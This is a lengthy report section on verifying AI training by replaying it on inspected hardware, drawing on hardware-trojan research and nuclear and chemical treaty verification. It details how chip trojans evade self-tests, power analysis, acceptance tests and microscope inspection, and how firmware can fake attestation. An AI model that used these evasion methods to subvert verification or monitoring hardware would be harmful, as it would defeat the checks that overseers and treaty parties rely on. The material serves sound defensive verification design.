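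Becker and colleagues designed a trojan for the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, but did not manufacture the altered chip. Part of the generator holds 256 random bits. The trojan fixes all but 32 of them, leaving about 4 billion possibilities, which an attacker could search quickly. The output still passed a standard set of statistical tests for randomness, and the generator passed its self-test because Becker and colleagues chose fixed bits that produced the expected checksum. A facility that relied on a chip's self-test could miss such a trojan.

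Their other example is closer to what an inspected party would fear. They altered two gates in an encryption circuit to use about 1.8 times as much power for certain inputs. The circuit still always gave the right answer, but an attacker who measured its power use could work out the secret key. The guard around a replay cluster would therefore have to control the power lines as well as the network cables.

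#### A single gate that stores charge

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) had a chip made with a trojan inside. They added a tiny circuit to an empty space in the finished layout of an open-source processor, as a dishonest factory could.

The trojan circuit takes a little charge from a nearby wire each time the wire switches between 0 and 1, and stores it in a capacitor. In normal use the wire rarely switches and the charge leaks away. A specially written program can make the wire switch rapidly, and after roughly a dozen switches the capacitor is full. The trojan then changes the processor bit that marks whether a program has administrator rights.

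The attack worked on all 10 chips that the team tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary benchmark programs did not trigger it. The simplest version adds one gate, compared with 91 for a digital circuit with a similar trigger. The trojan used at most about half a microwatt, but the processor's total power varied by several thousand microwatts from one program to another, so a power meter would be unlikely to reveal it.

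In a replay facility, the declared training code could contain the program that triggers such a trojan. Administrator rights might then allow other hidden instructions to change the calculation. Yang, Hicks and colleagues didn't test a GPU, but they expected a similar attack to be harder to detect on a more complex processor, though its duplicate circuits might make the trigger less reliable.

#### AI accelerators on programmable chips

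More recent experiments have targeted AI hardware directly. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) altered a tool that turns a trained neural network into a circuit for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can rewire after manufacture. The altered tool left the trained model unchanged but added a trojan to the last layer of the circuit.

The trojan counts the images the accelerator processes. From the fifth image onward, its most damaging version adds a large number to the score for one class, so the accelerator gives the same answer every time. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped from 92.96 percent to 10.12 percent. The tool's checks missed the trojan because they test a single input and then reset the circuit, so the counter never reaches five. The accelerator's speed and power use hardly changed.

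Ahmed and colleagues also describe an earlier trojan in a commercial accelerator design for FPGAs. It altered selected model weights as the accelerator loaded them and needed only 0.24 percent more circuitry. The operators of a replay facility would want to rule out this kind of interference, because the chip could calculate with different weights even if the trusted device sent the right checkpoint.

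These trojans made a classifier fail, which is much simpler than steering billions of weights to chosen values. Ahmed and colleagues used a counter as the trigger and left the study of triggers hidden in the input to later work. Their results show that an inspector should run long acceptance tests without resetting the machines, though an attacker could set the counter higher.

### Comparing a chip with its design

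If tests can't reveal a trojan, an inspector can take the chip apart. In the process Baker and colleagues describe, the manufacturer first discloses the design. The inspector then picks chips at random, and a laboratory strips away their layers one at a time and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. The laboratory compares the images with the declared layout and checks that this layout implements the declared circuit. This destroys the chip, so the inspector can't use this process on the chips that will do the replay.

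The inspector also has to check the declared circuit for backdoors. If Huawei or Nvidia put a trojan into the original design, every chip would still match the design file. Baker and colleagues list open designs and mathematical proofs of correctness as possible answers, but such proofs take a lot of work and are hard to apply to complex hardware. Manufacturers may also refuse to disclose their designs, although Baker and colleagues note that hackers have reportedly already stolen many AI chip designs, which could make disclosure less harmful to manufacturers than it looks.

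#### What the microscopes found

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well image comparison works on four chips, whose smallest features measured 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. The team couldn't alter the finished chips, so one group changed the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. This group made ten changes for each chip by adding or replacing logic cells, the small standard circuits from which designers build a chip. A second group had to find the changes without knowing where they were.

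The second group found 37 of the 40 changes among about 3.4 million cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms, some of them caused by dust or debris. For each chip, the microscope took 23 to 53 hours to photograph an area of 1 to 2 square millimeters, and the computer took another 2 to 5 hours to compare the images.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analyzed the same images with a better method, based on the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. This method found all the changes Puschner and colleagues had made. But they also found five pairs of cells on the 28-nanometer chip that this method can't distinguish, even though the cells in each pair do different things. In one pair, one cell passes a signal along unchanged and the other reverses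 it.

They used these pairs of look-alike cells to design backdoors for an open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometer version, or three in a 65-nanometer version, made the processor treat every program as if it had administrator rights. They simulated the altered designs but did not have the chips made. Designers can prevent this attack by avoiding cells that look alike, which makes the chip only slightly slower or larger. The parties could require this for a small trusted device, but they would have trouble getting Nvidia or Huawei to redesign an accelerator.

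Better imaging can expose some changes that ordinary images miss. Becker and colleagues had expected the wrong dopants to be extremely difficult to see. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues reported in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an electron microscope could distinguish all four combinations of dopants on a test chip. They had to photograph a layer close to the transistors, which took up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring.

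#### From a test chip to an AI chip

AI accelerators are far bigger than these test chips and have much smaller features. The silicon in an Nvidia H100 measures about 814 square millimeters. One microscope working at the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 28-nanometer chip would need about three and a half years to photograph a single layer of an H100. Photographing one layer of 100 such chips in six months would take about 700 microscopes.

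Faster equipment could reduce this a lot. Zeiss sells electron microscopes with 91 beams, and if each beam worked as fast as the one in the experiment, eight of them would be enough. But the H100 has much finer features than a 28-nanometer chip. If the images had to be four times as sharp in each direction, the work would grow 16-fold and the laboratory would need more than 120 of these microscopes.

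A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, so that a laboratory can photograph all the layers at the same time. The extra copies and microscopes would add to the cost. The laboratory could also save time by examining only the most critical parts, such as the circuits that check the chip's software, but an attacker who knew which parts it examined could put the trojan somewhere else.

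In 2024, researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute used X-rays from a particle accelerator to produce three-dimensional images of a tiny piece of a commercial 7-nanometer chip, with a resolution of 4 nanometers. Huawei's recent Ascend chips use a comparable manufacturing process. An inspector could therefore in principle see the circuits in such a chip, but nobody has shown that this method can search an entire AI accelerator for trojans.

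### What 100 clean chips prove

Suppose an inspector takes 100 chips at random from a large stock and the laboratory finds nothing wrong. If a share p of the stock contains a trojan and the laboratory always recognizes it, the chance of a clean sample is

(1 − p)^100

This chance is 5 percent when p is 2.95 percent. The inspector can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most 2.95 percent of the stock contains a trojan. If the laboratory recognizes only 90 percent of the trojans it examines, the formula becomes (1 − 0.9p)^100 and the limit rises to about 3.3 percent.

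| Clean chips in the sample | Limit if the laboratory finds every trojan | Limit if it finds 90% | Limit if it finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.33% | 0.60% |

The limits for imperfect inspection assume that the laboratory has an independent chance of finding the trojan on each chip. This is reasonable if it misses trojans because of dust or a blurred image. But if the attacker swapped two cells that look identical, the laboratory would miss the trojan on all 100 chips. A clean sample would therefore not be evidence against that type of trojan, however large the sample.

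A limit of 2.95 percent also gives little assurance about a whole cluster. If 2.95 percent of the chips in a stock have trojans, a cluster of 256 chips from that stock will contain about seven or eight chips with trojans on average, and the chance that it contains none is only about 1 in 2,100. A cluster of that size has a 95 percent chance of containing none only if the share of trojans in the stock is much lower. To be 95 percent confident that the share is that low, the inspector would have to destroy about 15,000 chips, which would cost $450 million at $30,000 each.

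Random sampling works much better against a trojan that the manufacturer puts into every chip. One or two samples may be enough if the laboratory knows what to look for. Sampling is weakest against a few doctored chips in a particular delivery. An inspector can make such targeting harder by taking chips from ordinary data centers at short notice, because the attacker wouldn't know which ones would end up in the facility. The inspector could also wait until after delivery to choose which chips to destroy, so that nobody can send clean ones to the laboratory and doctored ones to the cluster.

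### Firmware can change after the inspection

Taking a chip apart shows how the factory built it but reveals much less about its *firmware*, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip, because the manufacturer can usually replace firmware with an update. If the facility installs a new version the day after the inspection, the inspector can infer almost nothing about that version from the 100 clean chips.

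Many chips can report a hash of their firmware when they start. Baker and colleagues point out that the firmware itself may produce this report, so a malicious version could report the hash of a legitimate one. To rule this out, the laboratory might have to scan the memory that holds the first instructions the chip runs. Manufacturers often fix these instructions permanently in the chip, which prevents later tampering but also makes any flaw in them impossible to repair.

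Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that an attacker who gains control of the operating system can alter programs after the chip has produced a correct report at startup. Anyone with the manufacturer's secret keys could also, in principle, produce a valid report without having the chip. Gloria Z therefore thinks relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty.

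A replay facility has some advantages over an ordinary data center here. It already needs to keep old software versions to match the original rounding, so the parties can agree on one firmware version per cluster and allow no updates during a round of replays. Its machines have no outside network connection through which a manufacturer could change them. Where the firmware is in a separate memory chip, inspectors could also read it with their own equipment before and after each round.

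Baker and colleagues add that the parties would need a way to cancel the manufacturer's authority to approve updates. They also suggest a counter in the chip that increases whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. The counter would have to be part of the hardware, so the parties couldn't add one to the chips they already have.

### What each government suspects

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips. It also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

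Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. In August, its chief security officer wrote that they also had no kill switches or spyware, and argued that building in such features would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit. A Chinese inspector couldn't determine whether the H20 was safe from either Nvidia's denial or the regulator's allegation.

In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for advanced chips to be equipped with location verification before they are exported. One method is to send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the sender.

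A location check requires firmware that answers messages from outside. The check alone doesn't let anyone alter a calculation or read a model's weights, but a Chinese inspector couldn't easily tell what else the firmware might do. Nvidia's new tool for verifying who uses its chips and where probably won't reduce Beijing's suspicion.

China also has historical reasons to worry. For decades, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed US National Security Agency staff intercepting network equipment during shipping to install surveillance tools. A machine can therefore pose a risk even if its manufacturer is honest or based in a neutral country.

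American officials have similar concerns about Chinese equipment. In 2022, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment because of the risk to national security. Huawei has always denied putting backdoors in its products. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the power grid.

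Britain tried to deal with these suspicions through inspection. From 2010, a center funded by Huawei employed people with British security clearances to examine the company's telecom equipment and source code. In 2019, the center's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. The center had found serious defects in Huawei's software engineering, though British officials didn't attribute them to interference by the Chinese state. It had also struggled to confirm that the source code it examined was the code running in British networks. A replay facility with Ascend machines could have the same problem with the machines' firmware.

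### Would chips from unrelated suppliers help?

Baker and colleagues suggest running the same replay on machines from different suppliers. A Chinese developer trying to get a false match from both an Ascend cluster and an Nvidia cluster would have to compromise both and make them give the same false result on the same inputs.

That would be very difficult with trojans alone, but the developer might instead look for an ordinary software flaw that its training data could exploit on the Nvidia cluster. The two clusters should therefore also run software written by different teams.

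Comparing the clusters' results exposes a trojan that changes even a single weight, but only if honest machines always agree to the last bit. If the parties allow a tolerance, a trojan in one cluster can hide a change almost as large as the normal rounding difference.

A mismatch between two clusters doesn't show which one is wrong. A third supplier could break the tie, or a referee could settle the dispute with the Verde procedure. Comparing results won't reveal a chip that calculates correctly but leaks information, so the inspected party would still need a guarded room and would probably want the right to destroy the chips.

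Few suppliers are completely unrelated. TSMC makes AI chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply most of the fast memory in these chips. When the research firm TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C in 2025, it found silicon made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A shared factory makes leaks a more serious concern, because similar memory in both clusters could contain the same hidden circuit. A coordinated false match still wouldn't be easy, because an attacker would have to make two very different designs produce the same wrong weights.

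Rhyner and colleagues produced 200 identical training updates on AMD and Nvidia chips, the closest result so far to the agreement this defense needs. But both companies are American and rely on TSMC, so comparing their chips would give a Chinese inspector little assurance. A more useful experiment would repeat those updates on Ascend and Nvidia machines, then plant an error in one cluster to see whether the comparison detects it.

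## What nuclear arms control learned about equipment both sides must trust

Nuclear engineers have been trying since the late 1980s to build a measuring device that two rival states could trust. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that the objects entering the plant are real warheads and not dummies. Plutonium and uranium give off neutrons and gamma rays, so a radiation detector could help. But a detailed reading could also reveal how much plutonium a warhead contains and how its designers arranged it, which nuclear states keep secret. The owner therefore wants a device that reveals only whether the warhead is real, while the inspector wants to be sure the owner hasn't rigged the device to approve dummies.

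American and Russian treaties avoided this problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that no state has yet tried to confirm warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state. The historical record therefore consists mainly of prototypes, plus the simpler detectors that inspectors could use under New START, a US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026.

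### Certification and authentication

Nuclear specialists usually call the inspected party the *host*. *Certification* is how the host becomes confident that a device is safe to use near a warhead and can't store or transmit secrets. *Authentication* is how the inspector becomes confident that the device works as designed and reports true results.

Certification and authentication can undermine each other. To certify a device, the host may want to take it apart in private, which would also let the host alter it. To authenticate the device, the inspector would like to examine it after the measurement, but the host will refuse because it may by then contain classified data. A replay facility has the same conflict once its machines have held a model's weights.

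Most designs try to satisfy both sides with an *information barrier*, a system that processes the detailed measurement internally and shows only pass or fail, for example with a green or red light. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and Finney, 2012) reproduces a design from 2000 with a "security watchdog" that reacts if somebody opens the enclosure. An optical fiber or similar one-way link carries the result to a simple display.

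The device also needs a rule for what counts as a warhead. It can either check a few agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, or compare the object's radiation with a *template*, a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might get such a warhead by picking one at random from a deployed missile.

### What governments built

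In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative to develop a system for checking weapon material released from the two countries' defense programs (IAEA 2001). Russian scientists at VNIIEF, a nuclear weapons center in Sarov, designed an information barrier called AVNG with support from the American laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. AVNG checked whether plutonium was present, whether it weighed more than 2 kilograms, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1 (Yan and Glaser, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*).

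American laboratories built a separate system and demonstrated it to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000. It confirmed six properties of a plutonium object while displaying only yes or no for each. Four computers collected the data from its detectors and a fifth combined them.

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, before AVNG was ready. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* reports that new governments in Washington and Moscow had concluded that the project was a success and that each state should negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. Those negotiations never took place. The two countries finished AVNG under another agreement, and in June 2009 an audience from both countries watched it measure several kilograms of plutonium in Sarov.

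The two demonstrations showed that an information barrier can measure plutonium without displaying the details. They were a much weaker test of trust, because neither host was trying to pass off a fake. The initiative ended for reasons other than equipment failure, so its end doesn't show that rivals would never have accepted such a device.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first to pair a state that had nuclear weapons with one without them. Their first prototype detected cobalt-60 in place of the material in a real weapon, so the engineers could work together without discussing secrets. The second measured the ratio of two kinds of plutonium. The partners used a simple 8-bit processor and published the software and circuit diagrams.

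China has experience with this problem too. In 2011 an institute of its nuclear weapons academy completed an information barrier that checked six properties of plutonium. Yan worked at that institute as well as at Princeton.

None of these projects produced a device that both sides of a treaty would accept. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded that no system had met two conditions for success in almost 30 years of research. The host must not object to using the device on a classified object, and the inspector must have high confidence in the result, which might require access to the device afterwards.

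The main obstacle is that engineers have no accepted way to prove that an electronic system is free of vulnerabilities. Yan and Glaser's review described fears of hidden trapdoors and leaks as serious obstacles to using information barriers. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) still called authentication an open problem. Kowitt and colleagues, citing a later version of Yan and Glaser's review, say that current inspection techniques can't rule out undeclared circuits among millions of tiny transistors.

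### Who had the device last?

If one party was the last to be alone with a detector, the other has to distrust that party. For example, an inspector might examine a detector on Monday and find nothing wrong, the host might take it away on Tuesday to check that it is safe, and the two might use it together on Wednesday. The inspector then learns little from Monday's examination, because the host could have changed the detector on Tuesday. If the inspector has it alone on Tuesday instead, the host has the same reason to worry.

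*Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) therefore asks who supplies the equipment and who has custody of it just before the inspection. It reports that most projects end up assuming the host will supply it. This makes certification fairly easy, since the host knows what it built. But authentication becomes extremely difficult, because the inspector has to examine the host's device at the host's site, perhaps with the host's tools. A researcher quoted by Princeton Engineering (2019) warned that a host could build a machine that "always gives you a green light when you want it to."

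Under New START, inspectors could supply the equipment themselves. They had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it while an inspector watched, and kept it in a building the host controlled between uses. Before a measurement, inspectors mainly checked that the detector responded to a test source. They did little to check the attached counter's software for tampering.

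Both sides could accept this because the equipment only counted neutrons, which reveals very little about a weapon. Inspectors used it mainly to confirm that an object on a missile or bomber was non-nuclear. New START is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree on detailed rules for handling each other's equipment, but weak evidence that they would do so for a machine that processes their most valuable secrets.

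#### Testing a device after the host has had it

Vavrek and colleagues developed a way for inspectors to check equipment that the host has had in its possession. The inspector first runs the detector with a secret series of random settings and records the results, then runs the same series again after the host returns the detector. Radioactive decay is random, so the two sets of readings won't be identical, but a difference too large to be chance suggests tampering.

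One possible attack exploits the detector's clock. The host removes 10 percent of a warhead's gamma-emitting material and alters the detector's software to count 10 percent of the gamma rays twice, but only during the inspection. An ordinary test on another day would find nothing. A series of tests that also varies the clock setting could catch the change. In trials with a gamma-ray detector, this method exposed two types of tampering.

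This method would work even better on a deterministic replay machine, because the inspector could look for a single-bit difference. However, it would probably still miss a trojan with a secret trigger.

#### Letting the host keep the device

Philippe and colleagues thought that inspector-supplied equipment might have more potential than people assumed. They proposed a barrier that the inspector supplies for one inspection and never gets back:

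1. The host takes custody of the device while the inspector watches, and may run some initial tests.
2. The host uses it on the warheads in the inspector's presence. It commits to the results but does not yet reveal them.
3. The host becomes the owner of the device and can test it for as long as it likes, or take it apart.
4. Once satisfied that the device was honest, the host reveals the results.

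A dishonest device could leak information through deliberately wrong verdicts, and so could a replay cluster. The delay gives the host time to repeat the measurements and study the device, so it might discover this before releasing anything.

A replay facility could borrow this procedure. The inspected party could commit to each verdict by hashing it together with a long random number. Without the random number, the inspector could hash the words "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched. The machine would also have to sign its verdicts, so that the inspected party couldn't commit to a false one. At $30,000 a chip, giving up a 256-chip cluster after one round of replays would cost about $7.7 million, compared with $600 million for the 20,000 chips in the original training run.

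### Picking one device and taking the others apart

Random selection lets the parties examine equipment without damaging the unit they will use. For example, the host brings ten identical circuits, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine to a laboratory. If the host has doctored one circuit, the inspector has only a 10 percent chance of picking it for the measurement. If the host has doctored all ten, the laboratory could detect the tampering in any of the nine it examines.

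A research team at Princeton and Microsoft thought random selection could largely prevent the host from swapping circuits during assembly or shipping (*Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, Institute of Nuclear Materials Management workshop proceedings, 2014). American engineers had already used it for a barrier they built between 2005 and 2008, along with blind buying, in which the supplier doesn't know what the parts are for.

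The method can also protect the host. Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspector supplies *n* copies of the device. The host destroys all but two to check them, and the parties then use those two interchangeably. They give the chance that a malicious substitution goes undetected as

p = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

The formula gives the chance that the two surviving copies are exactly the two that the inspector altered, which is 1 in 45, or about 2.2 percent, with ten copies. If the inspector alters only one copy, it survives with probability 2/n, or 20 percent. The parties might notice if the two survivors gave different verdicts, but a copy that gave correct verdicts and secretly stored data would not stand out, so 20 percent is the more relevant figure for a host worried about leaks.

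The Princeton and Microsoft team also noted that a laboratory may miss a trojan that the factory put into every copy, especially one that depends on temperature or the aging of the transistors. Or a trojan might become active only during the real measurement, and the host won't let the inspector examine that unit afterwards. The team doubted that truly skeptical parties would ever accept an electronic barrier, though it considered the British-Norwegian one strong.

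Random selection would be expensive for whole replay clusters. If the inspector supplied ten clusters of 256 chips and the inspected party destroyed eight, the destroyed chips alone would cost about $61 million. Laboratories also have not demonstrated imaging nearly fast enough to examine all 2,048 of them. Random selection makes more sense for small parts, such as the trusted device that checks an accelerator's outputs.

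### Using simpler electronics

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics simple enough to check completely. They built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has only 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped its entire circuit from photographs.

| Information barrier | Main processors | Software |
|---|---|---|
| American system shown to Russia in 2000 | Intel 386 and 486 | DOS and Windows |
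| American system of 2005–2008 | A Windows computer, with an 8-bit Intel 8051-type chip for the barrier | Windows XP and custom code |
| British-Norwegian prototype | 8-bit ATmega 2560, 16 MHz | Custom, published |
| Kütt and Glaser's prototype | 8-bit MOS 6502, 1 MHz | About 4,000 bytes of machine code |

A processor designed in the 1970s is also very unlikely to contain a trojan meant to subvert warhead inspections, because its designers could not have known that inspectors would use it that way. Its limited computing power leaves little room for hidden software.

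The prototype counts 262,144 gamma rays from an object, sorts them into 12 energy ranges and calculates a score for how far the totals differ from a template's. Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times, then another 150 times with a weak cesium source added. The two sets of scores were clearly separate, and each measurement needed only two or three minutes at the count rate they expected in an inspection.

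Kütt and Glaser used small laboratory sources, though, and still had to add their own circuit boards to connect the detector. Companies still make the 6502, so an inspector would have to confirm that a particular chip was old or matched the original design. They planned to study X-ray microscopy as a way to do this.

Kowitt and colleagues went further and removed the processor. Their barrier consists of about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and single transistors, that an inspector can X-ray or test one by one. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal from the detector. The barrier counts neutrons that arrive within two agreed time windows and shows the total on a row of lights. In tests it clearly distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. But measuring anything else requires adjusting or rebuilding the circuit, and the team hasn't yet worked out how to authenticate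 the detector, cables and power supply around it.

Another approach is to avoid recording the secret at all. In the Princeton and Microsoft team's illustration, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares two buckets, each holding 100 marbles minus the secret number. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then checks that each bucket now holds 100 marbles. If the cups differ, he has at least a 50 percent chance of noticing, and after five rounds Alice's chance of cheating undetected is about 3 percent. The team proposed applying this method to warheads, using neutron detectors that the host preloads with the negative of a warhead's image. Replay can't work this way, because a machine has to load the real weights to repeat the training. The equivalent would be a zero-knowledge proof of the whole calculation.

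### How far the comparison holds

A replay machine is far more complicated than any of these devices. An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion transistors, nearly 19 million times as many as a 6502. One training update for a large model can require 3 × 10^18 multiplications. At 10,000 multiplications a second, a 6502 would need almost 10 million years to do them.

A very simple processor could still do the last step, which is comparing two 32-byte hashes. It couldn't calculate those hashes, since hashing a 2-terabyte checkpoint at 1,000 bytes a second would take more than 60 years. Even the small trusted device in Cankaya's design would therefore need modern electronics, and the inspector would have to trust some chips that nobody can check transistor by transistor.

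*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties (2023)* notes that nuclear inspections offer no obvious precedent for checking software or computer hardware. Nuclear inspectors also didn't need access to much of a country's valuable research, whereas replay requires access to the model itself. A warhead could trigger a trojan in a detector only through its radiation, which can carry far less information than the training data for a replay.

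In other respects, the replay inspector has an easier job. A warhead inspector can't take the weapon away, and once the host has dismantled it, nobody can measure it again. If the detector gave a false reading, the inspector may never find out. The parties to a replay can repeat the calculation on several machines. As long as the inspected party keeps the files, they can do so years later, on chips that didn't exist during the first replay.

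The replay inspector doesn't need a template either, because the correct result of a replay follows from the declared inputs and the rules of arithmetic. A template measurement, by contrast, is useless if the reference warhead was a fake.

These advantages mostly concern authentication. They make it reasonable to use accelerators that nobody has fully authenticated, as long as the parties can compare several of them, which they couldn't do with a lone detector in front of a warhead. The advantages are smaller if the replay allows a tolerance, because the tolerance can hide a rigged machine's false results, just as the randomness of radioactive decay can hide a rigged detector's.

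Recomputing does not help with certification, so the inspected party would still need protection against leaks. Baker and colleagues say states still have to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure. A public trial like the one at Los Alamos in 2000 would be a sensible start, especially if the visitors could try to steal a worthless model from the cluster.

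## International laboratories that test samples for treaties

Few warhead detectors have got past the prototype stage, but nuclear inspectors send more than a thousand samples a year to laboratories. The IAEA tests uranium and plutonium from civilian nuclear sites, and the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, looks for traces of banned chemicals. Many of the laboratories they use belong to member governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

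### From a nuclear plant to Seibersdorf

IAEA inspectors collect two kinds of sample. Nuclear material samples are small amounts of uranium, plutonium or dissolved spent fuel, which the IAEA checks against the state's accounts. Environmental samples are wipes that inspectors rub over surfaces, because a few stray particles can reveal work that a state did not declare. Inspectors collected 565 nuclear material samples and 600 environmental samples in 2023, according to the IAEA.

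The agency's own laboratories are in Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Nuclear material arrives there in anonymous, bar-coded containers with a list of the measurements the agency wants (IAEA, 2012). The scientists don't know which country a sample came from. They report their findings to the safeguards department, which evaluates them, so the scientists don't have to decide whether a government broke the rules. *A worldwide network of laboratories, expertise, and technical support* (Deron and Wenzel, 1986) shows that the IAEA separated measurement from evaluation in this way from early on.

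Seibersdorf analyzes nearly all the nuclear material samples but can handle at most 20 percent of the environmental samples, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024). At 600 wipes a year, the agency has to send at least 480 to laboratories run by member states. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports 26 qualified laboratories across 13 countries and the European Commission.

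Qualifying a new laboratory for this network takes two to five years. Balsley and colleagues, who work at the IAEA, report that the number of environmental samples doubled in a decade while the network hardly grew. Processing an environmental sample now takes a month longer on average than in 2019.

The IAEA checks the laboratories through regular exercises in which they measure similar material and compare their results. Seibersdorf also takes part in such exercises, and tests its instruments on reference materials with certified compositions.

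The IAEA's regular budget pays for core work such as inspections. The agency says it relies heavily on extra money and equipment from member states to develop new capabilities. Its last big expansion at Seibersdorf cost about €80 million.

### The laboratory inside the Rokkasho plant

The IAEA works in a laboratory at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, on the site it inspects. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) built a plant there to dissolve spent nuclear fuel and recover the plutonium. In full operation, the plant would produce about 350 inspection samples a year. Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai (2023), in *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, explain that the laboratory exists so that inspectors can get timely results. Shipping that many samples elsewhere would be impractical.

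JNFL owns the plant, and Japan's power utilities own 90 percent of JNFL, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. The IAEA and Japan, not JNFL, have jointly run the laboratory since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, and both supply scientists.

The Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), a nonprofit foundation that supports the government, handles Japan's side of the work. At nuclear sites, NMCC inspectors check the operators' declarations while IAEA inspectors make their own checks, and the two share equipment such as cameras and seals. So the Japanese scientists who measure the plutonium don't work for the company that produced it. An AI treaty could copy this by having a national AI office, rather than the developer, send staff to a shared replay facility.

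The laboratory still depends on the plant for its samples, which travel from the tanks through the operator's pneumatic tubes. The IAEA monitors the sampling and the transfer because even a perfect measurement would be worthless if somebody swapped a bottle on the way. A replay facility would detect a swapped file because the hashes would not match.

Rokkasho shows that an inspecting body and its host can run a laboratory together for two decades. It is weaker evidence that rivals could do the same, since Japan has long cooperated closely with the IAEA and had little reason to fear that the agency's scientists would steal its technology. A joint laboratory can also be underused for long periods. In 2012 the Rokkasho laboratory was handling about 80 samples a year, less than a quarter of its capacity, because the plant wasn't in full operation.

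### How the OPCW chooses its laboratories

The OPCW has a small laboratory but relies on *designated laboratories* in member states to analyze samples off-site. To be designated, a laboratory needs recognized accreditation and good grades in the organization's proficiency tests. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the tests cover sample handling and the written report as well as the chemistry. In a typical test, one laboratory adds a few relevant chemicals to samples of soil, water or other material, and the candidates have about two weeks to identify the chemicals.

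To hold OPCW designation, a laboratory must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests and scored at least two As and a B in the last three it took. If a designated laboratory does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its status, and either way stops sending it real samples.

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, four of them suspended. The laboratories' test grades don't follow political alliances. China's two laboratories, Russia's two and Iran's one got an A in every test they took from 2023 to 2025. Britain's laboratory and one of the two American ones each got a B in 2023, and laboratories in Japan, India, Poland and Romania have had Cs since then.

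A shared exam is one of the easiest features for a replay network to copy. The treaty body could give every candidate laboratory the same training segments and ask which segments match their declared results. Some segments could come from Gensyn's Open-1B run, but laboratories with Ascend chips or Google's TPUs would need other material because Gensyn's software doesn't support those chips.

### Splitting a chemical sample

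The treaty's rules on samples are in its verification annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Staff of the inspected site normally take the sample while the inspectors watch. Where possible, the inspectors analyze it on-site with equipment they have brought. The inspected state may check this equipment on arrival and reject anything that doesn't match the approved description. It may also keep part of every sample.

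If the inspectors need an outside analysis, the OPCW's director-general must choose at least two designated laboratories to do it. An inspected state can refuse a particular inspector in advance, but the annex does not give it a similar right to refuse a laboratory.

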